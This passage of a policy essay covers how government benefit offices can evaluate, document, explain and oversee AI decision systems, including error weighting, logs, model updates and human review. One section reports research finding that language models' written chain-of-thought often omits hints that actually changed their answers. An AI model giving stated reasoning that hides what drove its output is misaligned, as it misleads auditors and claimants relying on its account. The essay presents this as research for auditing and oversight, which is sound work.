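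| Weight of a wrongful denial | Staff (5,000 × weight + 5,000) | AI (6,000 × weight) | Lower cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 6,000 | AI |
| 3 | 20,000 | 18,000 | AI |
| 5 | 30,000 | 30,000 | Tie |
| 10 | 55,000 | 60,000 | Staff |

Switching to the AI removes 5,000 wrongful awards and adds 1,000 wrongful denials. The switch is worthwhile if one wrongful denial is less bad than five wrongful awards.

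The tie at a weight of five is imprecise. If the office estimated the AI's error rate from a sample of 1,000 claims, the true number of wrongful denials could plausibly be between 4,500 and 7,500. At 7,500, the tie would fall to a weight of two, and below 5,000 the AI would be the better choice at every weight. With a sample of 10,000, the tie could still lie between about three and ten, even if the staff's figures were exact. An office relying on this calculation should report the range of weights for which its conclusion holds.

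If appeals correct half of the wrongful denials on both sides, the staff leave 2,500 uncorrected and the AI leaves 3,000, so the tie moves to ten. But someone who wins an appeal after months of waiting has gone without the money for those months, so a corrected denial should still count, though less than an uncorrected one.

### Whether another safeguard is worth its cost

Besides relying on staff alone or AI alone, the office could use the AI and have officials check the denials it recommends. The US Supreme Court's 1976 decision in *Mathews v. Eldridge* offers a way to decide whether such a check is worthwhile.

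Social Security stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution did not require a hearing before the benefits stopped, since he could have one afterwards. It weighed three factors: the private interest at stake; the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure and the probable value of more procedure; and the government's interest, including the money and work that more procedure would require.

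Suppose half of the benefit office's 100,000 claimants qualify. The AI then makes 44,000 correct awards and recommends 56,000 denials, of which 6,000 are wrong. If an official spent 20 minutes on each recommended denial, the work would take about 18,700 hours a year, or ten full-time staff, and cost about $930,000 at $50 an hour.

If the officials caught half of the wrongful denials, each correction would cost about $310, which is worth paying for a benefit of $15,000 a year. The officials would presumably also turn some correct denials into wrongful awards. If a wrongful denial counts three times as much as a wrongful award, they would have to make 9,000 of these errors to cancel out the improvement. Checking the awards in the same way would cost another $730,000 and, in this example, catch nothing.

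The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that officials catch half the errors. If they caught only 1%, each correction would cost more than $15,000, and the office should spend the money on something else.

*Mathews* also shows that the inputs can easily mislead. The reversal rates quoted in the case ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same programme, depending on which decisions the parties counted. The majority thought a disability claimant's need was probably less urgent than a welfare recipient's, because disability benefits did not depend on poverty. A dissenting opinion noted that Eldridge's family had lost their home and furniture after his payments stopped.

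Mashaw argued soon after *Mathews* that its test neglected values such as dignity and equality. The Court also assessed procedures by how they worked in typical cases, not in rare exceptions. The test is therefore useful for deciding whether a routine check is worth its cost, but it does little to protect people whose cases are unusual.

### What an average can hide

An AI system could pass all the tests above and still treat some claimants intolerably. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 claims rest mainly on mental illness, and the AI wrongly denies 1,500 of them, or 30%. It gets only 4.7% of the other claims wrong, so its overall error rate is still 6%. The office needs separate error limits for different groups, including those that discrimination law protects and those defined by type of claim.

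A limit on error has to specify which error rate it covers. For example, a system might wrongly deny 10% of the claimants who qualify and wrongly pay 10% of those who don't, in each of two groups of 1,000 people. If 600 people in the first group qualify, 60 of its 420 denials are wrong, or 14%. If only 200 qualify in the second, 20 of its 740 denials are wrong, or 3%. The system is equally accurate for both groups when measured by the share of qualifying claimants it denies, but much worse for the first group when measured by the share of denials that are wrong. An imperfect system generally can't equalise all such rates when groups qualify at different rates. The argument over the COMPAS reoffending scores was largely about which of these rates mattered.

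For benefits, the best error rate to limit is usually the share of qualified people whom the system refuses, because this is the risk that a qualified applicant faces. A sensible rule would be that the AI may not refuse qualified people in any group more often than staff do, unless the difference is small enough to be due to chance. The office will have to review extra cases from small groups, because with only a few cases even a large difference could be due to chance.

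The overall error rate barely reflects mistakes on rare kinds of case. If an illness appears in 50 of an office's roughly 100,000 claims a year and the AI gets every one wrong, the overall rate rises by only 0.05 percentage points. The office can collect old files of that kind, or write realistic ones, and test the AI on them. As a rule of thumb, after a run of tests without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as three divided by the number of tests, or about 5% after 60 tests. Where the office can't find enough files, people should decide these claims.

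Severe errors, such as refusing someone who is dying or cutting off a person who has no other income, need a different kind of limit. The office can't realistically promise that these will never happen, but it can list them in advance and, as soon as one occurs, suspend the AI's use for that type of case until somebody finds the cause. This would also make concrete the US requirement that agencies have a plan to stop using a high-impact system that performs badly.

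### Who may choose the weights

Data cannot establish that a wrongful denial is three times as bad as a wrongful award. William Blackstone's maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer implies that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, but few people would apply that ratio to an error of a few dollars in a benefit payment.

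The legislature has the best claim to choose how much weight each kind of error gets, because it decides who deserves support and how much public money to risk. Legislatures rarely state these weights, but they sometimes imply them. For example, the food assistance error rate gives equal weight to a dollar of overpayment and a dollar of underpayment, and no weight to people who wrongly received nothing.

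If the law doesn't set the weights, a senior official should choose them and sign the decision. OMB's rules already require a named individual to sign to accept the risk, and Canada requires approval from a department's deputy head at Level III and from the Treasury Board at Level IV. The agency should publish the weights for comment before it sees any test results, because otherwise it could pick whichever weights favour the system it wants to buy. It also has a reason to give wrongful denials little weight, since they save it money.

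The developer shouldn't decide how much error is acceptable, although this can happen without anyone noticing. Many systems produce a score and recommend denial below a cut-off. Raising the cut-off produces more wrongful denials and fewer wrongful awards, so whoever sets it is trading one against the other. The contract should give the office control of the cut-off.

The office must also keep its weights separate from the legal test for an individual claim. If it counted a wrongful denial as five times as bad as a wrongful award and aimed only to minimise weighted errors, it would grant any claim with more than a one-in-six chance of being valid. It can't do this where the law requires claimants to show that they probably qualify. It can still use the weights to choose between systems that apply the law. The unequal weights are also open to challenge, because a test based only on which answer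 is more likely treats the two kinds of error as roughly equal.

### When the human record is poor

Comparing a system's errors with people's is least useful where people have done the job badly. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort applications, based on its own earlier admissions. The program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, as the school's selectors evidently had. The British Medical Journal observed that the program was "merely reflecting" bias "already in the system".

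If the school had judged the program by how often it agreed with the selectors, the program would have looked good because it copied their prejudice. An agency can avoid this mistake by having independent reviewers check the decisions against the law. But it could still adopt a discriminatory system on the grounds that the staff discriminated just as much. A court that finds unlawful discrimination is unlikely to accept this as a defence, and a standard shouldn't allow it either.

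A baseline can also deteriorate. Suppose the benefit office loses a third of its staff, and the error rate among those who remain rises from 10% to 18%. An AI system with a 15% error rate would now count as an improvement, although it would have failed the same test a year earlier. A government could create the case for automation by underfunding the staff it wants to replace. To prevent this, the standard could use the best error rate the office has sustained in recent years, and add a fixed ceiling.

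Once the AI has taken over most of the claims work, the human baseline will go out of date. The office could keep it current by giving a small random sample of claims to trained staff each year, without showing them the AI's recommendation. This would also preserve some of the expertise the office needs for appeals and for days when the system fails.

The fairest comparison for an AI system is with what the same money could achieve in other ways. The DWP, for instance, changed a much larger share of awards on reconsideration once it started asking claimants for missing evidence. If an AI system would cost $5 million, the office should estimate how many errors it could prevent by spending that money on telephone calls to claimants.

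## What must be recorded and explained

Auditors need a decision record for every case and a file about the AI system as a whole to check whether it stays within its error limit and to find out what caused the wrong decisions.

### The decision record

Suppose the benefit office's system recommends refusing a claim from a woman with a back injury. Her doctor wrote that she could walk no more than 20 metres, but the scanning software turned this into 200, and the model received the scanned text. An auditor who had only the doctor's letter would blame the model, and the office might spend months trying to fix it. With the scanned text as well, the auditor could find the fault in minutes.

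The record therefore has to hold what the model received, as well as what the claimant sent. For a system that recommends decisions, a full record would look like this:

| Field | What to store | What an auditor can find out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs | Date and time of every run on the case, including those that staff discarded | Whether an official reran the system until it gave a convenient answer |
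| Inputs | Text and data exactly as the model received them, and a list of documents in the file that it did not receive | Whether the model lacked a document or got a garbled one |
| Instructions | The office's standing instructions to the model, and its settings | Whether the office gave it the wrong rule |
| Version | Dated identifiers for the model and for the software around it, such as a search tool | Which other cases the same fault may have affected |
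| Output | The complete score, recommendation or draft, before anyone edits it | Whether a mistake began with the system or the official |
| Human action | Who reviewed the output, which documents they opened, what they changed and why | Whether anyone really checked it |
| Decision and reasons | The findings of fact, the legal rule, and the evidence for each finding | Whether the law and the evidence support the result |
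| Later events | Appeals, corrections and their causes | Whether the same fault keeps coming back |

Offices are most likely to neglect recording what people did. A logged click on "approve", for example, does not show whether anyone checked the output. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that ordinary logs, which hold inputs, outputs, versions and errors, miss many serious failures because those failures arise from confusion over who was supposed to check what.

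Storage costs little. At five megabytes each, 100,000 records would take up 500 gigabytes, which fits on one ordinary disk. The risk to privacy is more serious, because the records contain medical evidence. The office can reduce this risk by referring to documents in the existing case file instead of copying them, provided it also stores a digital fingerprint of each document. A fingerprint is a short code that no longer matches if anyone alters the original.

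The office must also keep the records long enough for appeals and audits. The EU rule, set out in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, requires public bodies to keep a high-risk system's logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months unless other laws provide otherwise. The average UK social security appeal took 37 weeks. The UK is outside the EU, but an office with similar delays that deleted its logs after six months would have none to show the tribunal in a typical case. A sensible minimum is the time allowed to file an appeal, plus the time the appeal takes, plus a year or two for auditors.

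### The system file

A decision record can't show whether anyone tested the system or who approved it. To fill this gap, Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", which US agencies would add to the official record whenever they adopt an AI system to make rules or decide cases. The dossier is not current law, but it is the most complete list available of what to record for public decisions, and an agency could adopt most of it voluntarily.

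The file starts with the system's purpose and its role in the decision. It has to state whether a person reviews every output, how much discretion that person has, and whether they use it in practice. It then describes the data the developer trained the system on and the data the system processes in use. Suppliers of large language models rarely disclose all their training data, so this part may be largely a list of known gaps, which is still useful to an auditor.

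The agency then records the test results, broken down by group and type of case, and any attempts to make the system fail. If it found a weakness that it couldn't fix, it explains why it went ahead. The monitoring plan sets out how the agency will detect worsening performance and at what point it will step in. Caputo gives the example of a disability model trained on pre-pandemic claims, which may do badly on long COVID.

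A change log lists every update and the reason for it. The file also names the officials who own the system, authorise changes and review its performance. It lists the supplier's restrictions, such as what auditors may see and what the supplier treats as secret, so that a court can judge whether the secrecy is justified. Caputo would match these requirements to the stakes, so a program for sorting incoming mail would need very little documentation.

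A complete file can still mislead, because a bare accuracy rate, like the 91.9% at the Board of Veterans' Appeals, is easy to misread. Each result therefore needs the definition of error, the sample size, and the names of the people who judged it. The agency should also write the file as it goes along, because somebody who writes it a year later will have to guess. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documentation as optional and time-consuming, since many work on several projects at once.

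### What current rules ask for

Australia has one of the more detailed government standards. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* (2025) has 42 statements and 148 criteria, some required and others only recommended. It applies to systems that agencies buy as well as those they build.

The Digital Transformation Agency's standard is weaker on records than its length suggests. *Statement 4* requires "end-to-end auditability", but it lists the contents of audit logs, including the system version, only as things this "may include". According to the introduction to *Statement 7*, agencies must capture the information used to generate a decision, even with third-party tools. Yet the statement's one required criterion exempts third-party software products, and its criterion on putting version information in audit logs is only a recommendation. An agency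 that used a commercial model could plausibly say it met the standard without knowing which version had handled a given claim. The standard does have a useful rule that agencies must keep a system's compliance records after shutting it down.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, once the postponed duties take effect. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. But the law sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. Benefit systems have no equivalent list, so each provider has to decide which records are enough.

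The table above lists more than either set of rules requires. But the office's computers already handle most of this information while processing the claim, so the extra work is mainly in keeping it.

### When the supplier changes or withdraws the model

Many agencies will use a hosted model, which runs on a supplier's computers. The agency sends a file and gets text back. The supplier can change the model, or the filters and instructions around it, without telling anyone.

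*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how much nine model suppliers disclose about such changes. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, and five documented how a customer could stay on one. But customers can also use an alias, a fixed name that points to whatever model the supplier currently prefers. The model behind DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has changed several times since May 2024. Only two suppliers published a central list showing which version each alias pointed to, and none published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering requests was the one the supplier had tested for safety. One person did the scoring, using public documents and ordinary access. A government may be able to negotiate for more.

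What an auditor can reconstruct depends on the arrangement:

| Arrangement | What happened in the case | Running the case again |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agency stores its own copy of the model and the surrounding software | Clear from the record | Possible, apart from some random variation |
| The supplier still offers the dated version | Clear from the record | Possible, but the supplier may have changed filters or other software around it |
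| The agency used an alias | The output is clear, but perhaps not which model produced it | A new run may test a different model |
| The supplier has withdrawn the version | Clear from the record | Impossible |

Some suppliers let customers fix a "seed", a number that controls the random element in a model's output. Abraham and Bucknall point out that this reduces variation within one version of the model but does not stop the supplier from replacing that version. An agency that has saved the seed might wrongly believe it can repeat any decision.

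After a model is withdrawn, an auditor can still check the stored output against the documents, re-review a sample of decisions, and compare outcomes for similar claimants. But the auditor can no longer rerun a case with the claimant's name changed to test directly whether the name made a difference. Running that test on the replacement model would show only how the replacement behaves. The agency should run such tests before the old model is withdrawn, particularly on cases under appeal, and keep the results.

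An agency that can no longer rerun a model's past decisions is roughly where it was before it had any software, since nobody can rerun a human official's decisions either. Requiring every decision to remain repeatable for years would rule out most hosted models and seems excessive for ordinary benefit decisions. The requirement is fairer where the agency can store its own copy of a model that works as well as a hosted one.

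Agencies can sometimes check whether a supplier is running the model it claims to run. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a statistical test that compares a service's answers with those of a reference copy. The test can detect a supplier that secretly sends some requests to a compressed, cheaper version of the model. It requires a model whose weights are public. Otherwise, the agency has no reference copy and can only compare the service's current answers with older ones the agency has kept.

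### Recognising a material model change

A *material model change* is an update that changes outcomes, reasons or affected groups enough to call for new testing and notice. Requiring a full review of every minor fix would discourage agencies from making fixes. But an update that makes it harder to qualify for a benefit in effect changes the rule, and Caputo argues that the law should treat it as a rule change.

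The EU law defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that either affects compliance with the law or alters the system's intended purpose. This gives providers some reason to describe their future plans broadly. Caputo looks instead at whether an update changes the approval rate, the factors that drive results, the effects on different groups, or the model's basic design. Abraham and Bucknall propose triggers based on new capabilities, drift in behaviour, and changes to components.

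Component changes are easy to define, but many are harmless. Drift matters more to claimants, but the agency will notice it only by testing. The agency can combine the two by testing after every known component change and using the result to decide whether the change is material. Because suppliers may not announce changes, the agency should also run the test on a schedule, perhaps weekly.

Suppose the benefit office keeps 2,000 solved cases for this purpose. Running the old version twice gives different outcomes in 20 of them through ordinary random variation. The old version refuses 56% of the cases and the new one refuses 57%, so the two look nearly identical. But 70 cases have changed from award to refusal and 50 from refusal to award. These 120 changes are six times the ordinary variation. If 40 of the 70 new refusals involve mental illness, the update has made the system much harsher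 on that group while barely changing the overall refusal rate.

Outcomes can also stay the same while the reasons change. In Caputo's example, a retrained model relies on medical evidence instead of work history. Claimants need to know this because it affects which documents they should send. The office can look for such shifts by changing one fact at a time in the test cases and counting how often each change affects the result under the old and new versions.

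The office should set its thresholds before it sees the results. It might, for instance, treat a change as material if more than 3% of outcomes differ, or if wrongful refusals rise noticeably in any group. Caputo would then require the agency to update its file, give notice and explain the expected effects, which is much less than the public consultation a new regulation needs. Improvements count too, because if an update corrects a fault, the people whom the old version refused will want to know.

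### Three things called explanation

The woman with the back injury asks why the office refused her claim. She could get any of three answers.

The office could give a claimant its legal reasons, for example that she must be unable to walk 50 metres to qualify and her medical evidence put her limit at 200. She can contest these reasons immediately, because she knows what her doctor wrote. A tribunal can check them against the law and her file without knowing anything about AI.

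An auditor could tell a refused applicant which factors affected the output by running the system repeatedly with different inputs. If changing the distance from 200 metres to 20 turns her refusal into an award, and changing her surname makes no difference, then the outcome depended on the distance rather than the surname. These tests can expose an unlawful influence that would never appear in the legal reasons.

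An engineer could try to describe which of the model's internal calculations turned the file into a recommendation. For a large language model, this is still only partly possible. Such a description would be of little use to the claimant, though it may one day help developers find faults.

Laws often use "explanation" without specifying which kind. The EU right to an explanation, whose text appears in RGPD's *Article 86*, covers the role of the AI system in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken", which seems to mean mostly legal reasons. The Australian standard defines explainability as expressing the important factors that influenced a result, which is closer to what the auditor provides. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 5* requires agencies to explain how the system works in general but only recommends that they explain individual outputs. A person who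 has lost a benefit needs an explanation of the individual output more than a general one.

### Whether a model's stated reasoning can be trusted

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before giving an answer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes an explanation as faithful if it accurately reflects the causal factors that produced the output. There is now considerable evidence that chains of thought are often unfaithful in this sense, so they should not replace the other three kinds of explanation.

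In the basic experiment, researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that a particular answer is correct. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint. Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that it often didn't. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the experiment in 2025 with two models trained to reason at length. When the models used a hint, it appeared in the written reasoning about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek R1. Developers have since replaced both models, so the percentages are out of date.

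Other tests alter the reasoning. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes several that Lanham and colleagues developed, such as inserting a mistake into the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on the content of the reasoning. The paper reports that larger models generally did better on these tests, while *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports the opposite. The second account matches the original study, which found the reasoning of larger models less faithful on most tasks.

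However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites two 2025 studies, by Emmons and colleagues and by Von Arx, which found that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to reach the answer. A model adding up six months of irregular wages probably depends on the sums it writes down, but it doesn't need written reasoning to judge a claimant's credibility if it can do so in one step. The paper also cites 2026 work by Boppana and colleagues, who found that models often keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer.

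None of these studies tested benefit decisions, and their measurements are uncertain. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) suggests that the results depend partly on the classifier researchers use to judge whether the reasoning acknowledged an influence. Some suppliers also show customers only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit things the full reasoning included.

If a system's reasoning states that a claimant's nationality makes her less credible, the office has a serious problem and should stop using the system for such cases. The text is worth keeping as a source of leads for auditors, but the absence of a factor such as nationality is only weak evidence that the system ignored it, and shouldn't count as proof.

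An office can measure the problem on its own system. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be more consistent with themselves, describes a test in which researchers change the factor given as decisive in the reasoning and see whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. The office could also adapt the hint experiment by adding a colleague's note, "I would refuse this one", to 200 old files. Suppose 30 awards become refusals when the note is added, but only 5 do when the unaltered files are rerun. The note then caused about 25 of the refusals. If the stated reasoning mentions the note in 6 of the 30 cases, an official who relied on that reasoning would usually not know what had changed the decision.

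### The double-standard dispute

Nobody makes officials record every draft or sit through repeated tests of what influenced them, so it may seem unfair to ask this of software. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2019) argues that automated decisions do face an unrealistically high standard. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets out the reasoning in order to attack it. In slightly simplified form, it runs:

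1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to demand this.

The case for the first premise is that people are opaque too. They act on hunches, and the reasons they give afterwards often differ from their real ones. Zerilli and colleagues therefore want AI decisions to come with the kind of justification that people give each other, in terms of aims and evidence, rather than an account of a system's "architectural innards". The research on stated reasoning fits this view fairly well, since a model that doesn't mention the hint it used resembles an official who doesn't mention a prejudice. Software is more transparent than people in one respect, because an auditor can rerun it.

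The second premise is more doubtful, because two equally transparent systems can need different amounts of scrutiny. One reason is malfunction. When the scanner turned 20 metres into 200, the office could have given a sensible justification in terms of aims and evidence, but this would have concealed the fault. Finding it required technical detail about how the system was built.

The other reason is that a justification can sound right even when the system has the wrong target. Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that a widely used US health algorithm, meant to find patients who needed extra care, predicted what their care would cost. Health care spending was lower for Black patients than for equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. "This patient has a lower predicted need" would have seemed an acceptable reason to anyone who didn't know that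 the designers had trained the algorithm to predict cost.

Hill also rejects the second premise, arguing that human opacity is stable, similar from person to person, and reasonably safe, while AI opacity is none of these. We don't know exactly how an official reaches a decision, but we know from long experience roughly what officials do. AI systems change quickly, come from different data, and may discriminate in new and better-hidden ways. Hill's most dramatic example, borrowed from writers who worry about human extinction, is that an AI system might decide to turn the universe into paper clips, which no human would do.

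The objection to the inference is sound, but Hill overstates how uniform people are, as the gap between Social Security judges in the same office shows. Hill's argument is also much stronger against a hosted model that changes without notice than against a fixed version with five years of re-reviewed decisions. And it doesn't show that looking inside the model is the best response, since extensive testing may reveal strange behaviour sooner.

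The dispute matters less for setting a standard than it first appears, because several requirements hold on every view. The claimant should get legal reasons tied to evidence she can check, as she would from an official. The agency should keep the system's inputs, version and output, much as it keeps a human official's case file. It should test for unlawful influences, because discrimination law also binds officials and the test is easier to run on software. It should also be able to trace a malfunction, as we already expect with ordinary equipment such as a police breathalyser.

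Institutions cannot reasonably be required to give a full account of the inner workings behind every decision. Zerilli and colleagues reject this requirement, and the arguments from malfunction and wrong targets justify requiring technical detail only about a fault or a design. Hill's argument might support the requirement, but nobody can currently give such an account for a large language model. If a legislature thinks some decisions are too sensitive to make without one, it should require a fixed-rule program or a small scoring model for them.

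### Trade secrets and *State v. Loomis*

Sometimes an explanation exists but the supplier won't release it. The leading US case is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering, among other things, a COMPAS report that rated him a high risk. The company behind COMPAS wouldn't disclose how it weighted the answers to its questionnaire, which it considered a trade secret. Loomis argued that relying on a score he couldn't examine violated his right to due process.

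The court ruled against him, reasoning that he could see the report and check the information about himself, and that the COMPAS score was only one of several considerations. But it barred judges from relying on the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. It also required the reports they receive to carry warnings, including that the developer keeps its method secret and that the scores are based on data about groups. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. A *Harvard Law Review* note from that year argued that the warnings were unlikely to make judges more sceptical, because they didn't indicate how strong the criticisms of COMPAS were.

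Loomis had the inputs and the output but no way to connect them. Suppose a defendant discovers that a clerk entered four earlier arrests instead of one. He can prove the mistake, but he can't tell whether it raised his score from medium to high. Rerunning the program with the correct number would show him and reveal almost nothing about the formula, so secrecy is a poor excuse for refusing. ProPublica also audited COMPAS without the formula, by comparing people's scores with what they later did.

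When a challenger does need more, the usual answer is controlled disclosure, in which a court orders the supplier to show the confidential material to the judge and the challenger's experts, who may not pass it on. Caputo recommends this for AI systems and adds that a system too secret for anyone to evaluate should not make decisions affecting people's rights. Controlled disclosure preserves the supplier's commercial advantage but prevents it from using trade secrecy to block scrutiny. But experts are too expensive for someone contesting a few hundred dollars of benefits. It makes more sense for one expert to test the system on behalf of everyone it affects.

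With a hosted language model, the order also has to go to the company that holds the weights, because the agency doesn't have them. Even with the weights, an expert would still struggle to explain a single decision. It would be more useful for the order to cover the test results, the change log and supervised access to the exact version used, so that the expert can run altered cases through it. Suppliers may resist even this. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine suppliers had terms of service that restricted performance testing or competing uses in ways that could discourage independent evaluation.

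The office's own instructions to the model, and its cut-off score, work much like the internal rules that officials follow, and they are usually not the supplier's secrets. The office should publish them unless it can show that doing so would help people cheat, and even then it should give them to the tribunal.

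## Making human review catch errors

Good records help an auditor find a wrong refusal months later, but most rules on public AI also rely on a person to check the system's output before it reaches the claimant. How many errors the reviewer catches depends on which cases she sees, how much time she has, and how readily she trusts the output.

### Every case, flagged cases or a sample

Suppose the benefit office's AI gets 6,000 of 100,000 claims wrong each year. Reviewing every claim gives officials a chance to catch any error visible in the file, but at 20 minutes a claim, it takes about 33,300 hours. Reviewers will also see nearly 16 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so their attention may well drift.

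Reviewing only flagged claims, such as those where the model's confidence appears low, gives reviewers more time for each one, but they can't catch errors in unflagged claims.

A random sample of 1,000 claims would contain about 60 of the 6,000 errors, so even if reviewers caught all of them, about 5,940 people would still have a wrong decision. A sample can reveal recurring faults, but it protects the other claimants only if the office looks for the same faults in their files.

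### When human involvement counts as meaningful in law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision with serious consequences that is "based solely on automated processing". Adding a token reviewer doesn't exempt a decision from this rule. According to a 2019 summary by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, of its own and European guidance, reviewers need the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and they must weigh it up rather than "routinely" apply it.

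The UK has since written the idea into statute. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, whose rules on automated decisions took full effect on February 5, 2026, treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Public bodies may still make such decisions, but they must generally tell the people affected and let them give their views, get a human to intervene, and contest the result. The rules are stricter for health data. For example, an office could not let software alone decide disability claims from medical evidence unless claimants gave explicit consent, or the law required or authorised this and it served a substantial public interest. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can make regulations on what qualifies.

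The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives five criteria for human review. The reviewer should assess the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, be able to influence that outcome, have the discretion and authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. The reviewer should do this for every decision before it takes effect. Spot checks aren't enough, so an office that reviewed only flagged claims would be making solely automated decisions about the rest.

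A click doesn't count as human involvement either. *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers the ICO looked at thought their recruitment software only supported their decisions. In its case study, a manager reads the applications that the tool marks green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated. A benefit office could easily do the same by reading the files of people it intends to pay and skimming those of people it intends to refuse.

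This guidance may change. The consultation on it closed on May 29, 2026 (Burges Salmon, *Automated decision-making*, 2026), and as of August the ICO had not yet finalised a statutory code on AI (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026).

The EU's AI Act will add duties for benefit systems from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of *automation bias*, the human tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, which Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) discuss. Public bodies must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. For remote biometric identification, two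 such people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Mishcon de Reya also reproduces an exception for policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate.

These rules cover the reviewer's powers, training and timing, but none sets a minimum share of errors that she must catch. A well-trained official with full authority could meet them all and still approve most of the wrong denials she sees. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance testing can't easily handle a requirement for effective oversight.

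### Green's case against relying on reviewers

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Of these, 20 restrict solely automated decisions, 14 emphasise human discretion, and 7 call for meaningful human input. Green argues that they all assume people can oversee algorithms, while most of the research suggests that people can't do so reliably.

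Automation bias leads people to miss a problem because the system raised no alert, or to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence in front of them. Training reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it. Explanations can worsen the bias by making people trust a wrong recommendation more. People also reject good advice. In several parts of the United States, judges have frequently overridden an algorithm's recommendations to release defendants, which raised detention rates.

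Green traces part of the problem to the task itself. An agency usually adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to spot its mistakes, which can be harder than deciding the case from scratch.

Green's second objection is that requiring a reviewer can make a bad system look acceptable. Legislators worry less about accuracy if they believe a person will catch the errors, and the agency can blame the reviewer when something goes wrong. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, where the court trusted judges' discretion to guard against errors in COMPAS. It upheld the sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But a score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and if scores do change sentences, the court should have looked harder at whether they were accurate enough.

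Green would put the burden of proof on the agency, which would have to explain in writing why an algorithm suits the task and show by experiment that people can oversee it before adopting it. Developers would test this oversight first on laypeople, because that is quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would do it. The public or an elected body would have to approve the agency's report, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, must approve surveillance technology. The agency would also need a plan to keep monitoring its reviewers after launch.

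This burden is reasonable because only the agency can run the test on its own staff. However, Green's pessimism about reviewers may be less justified for benefit claims. Much of his evidence comes from predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, where a judge has no document that shows the right answer. An official reviewing a disability denial can read the doctor's letter and see that the claimant's walking limit is given as 20 metres, not 200.

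Where a task needs little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, because too much human involvement could make the decisions worse.

### Officials using AI advice

London's police are a clear example of reviewers trusting a system too much. Fussey and Murray, of the University of Essex, observed six trials of live facial recognition in 2018 and 2019. Cameras compared passers-by with a watchlist, and officers judged each match before stopping anyone. The check did some good, because officers rejected 16 of the 42 matches. But they judged the other 26 credible, and 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person. These numbers are small, and officers had to judge quickly in a moving crowd, which is much harder than reading a file.

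A larger and more recent experiment had a better result. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied a US child protection agency where teams of about five social workers have a few minutes to decide whether to investigate each reported family. For a random selection of the trial's 4,681 cases, the teams could also consult an algorithm. It used past child welfare records to score the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years, on a scale from 1 to 20. The teams didn't have to look at the score or follow it, but they consulted it in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

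Grimon and Mills then checked hospital records, which neither the teams nor the algorithm controlled. Children whose cases were reviewed with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families. The teams didn't simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their notes suggest that the tool spared them from searching through a family's history, so they could focus more on the current allegation. The gains were concentrated in the more complex cases.

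The effects on different groups are less certain. Gaps in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income roughly halved, but the changes weren't statistically significant, and Black children made up only 4% of the sample. The teams did investigate fewer Black children with low risk scores, without a detectable increase in harm.

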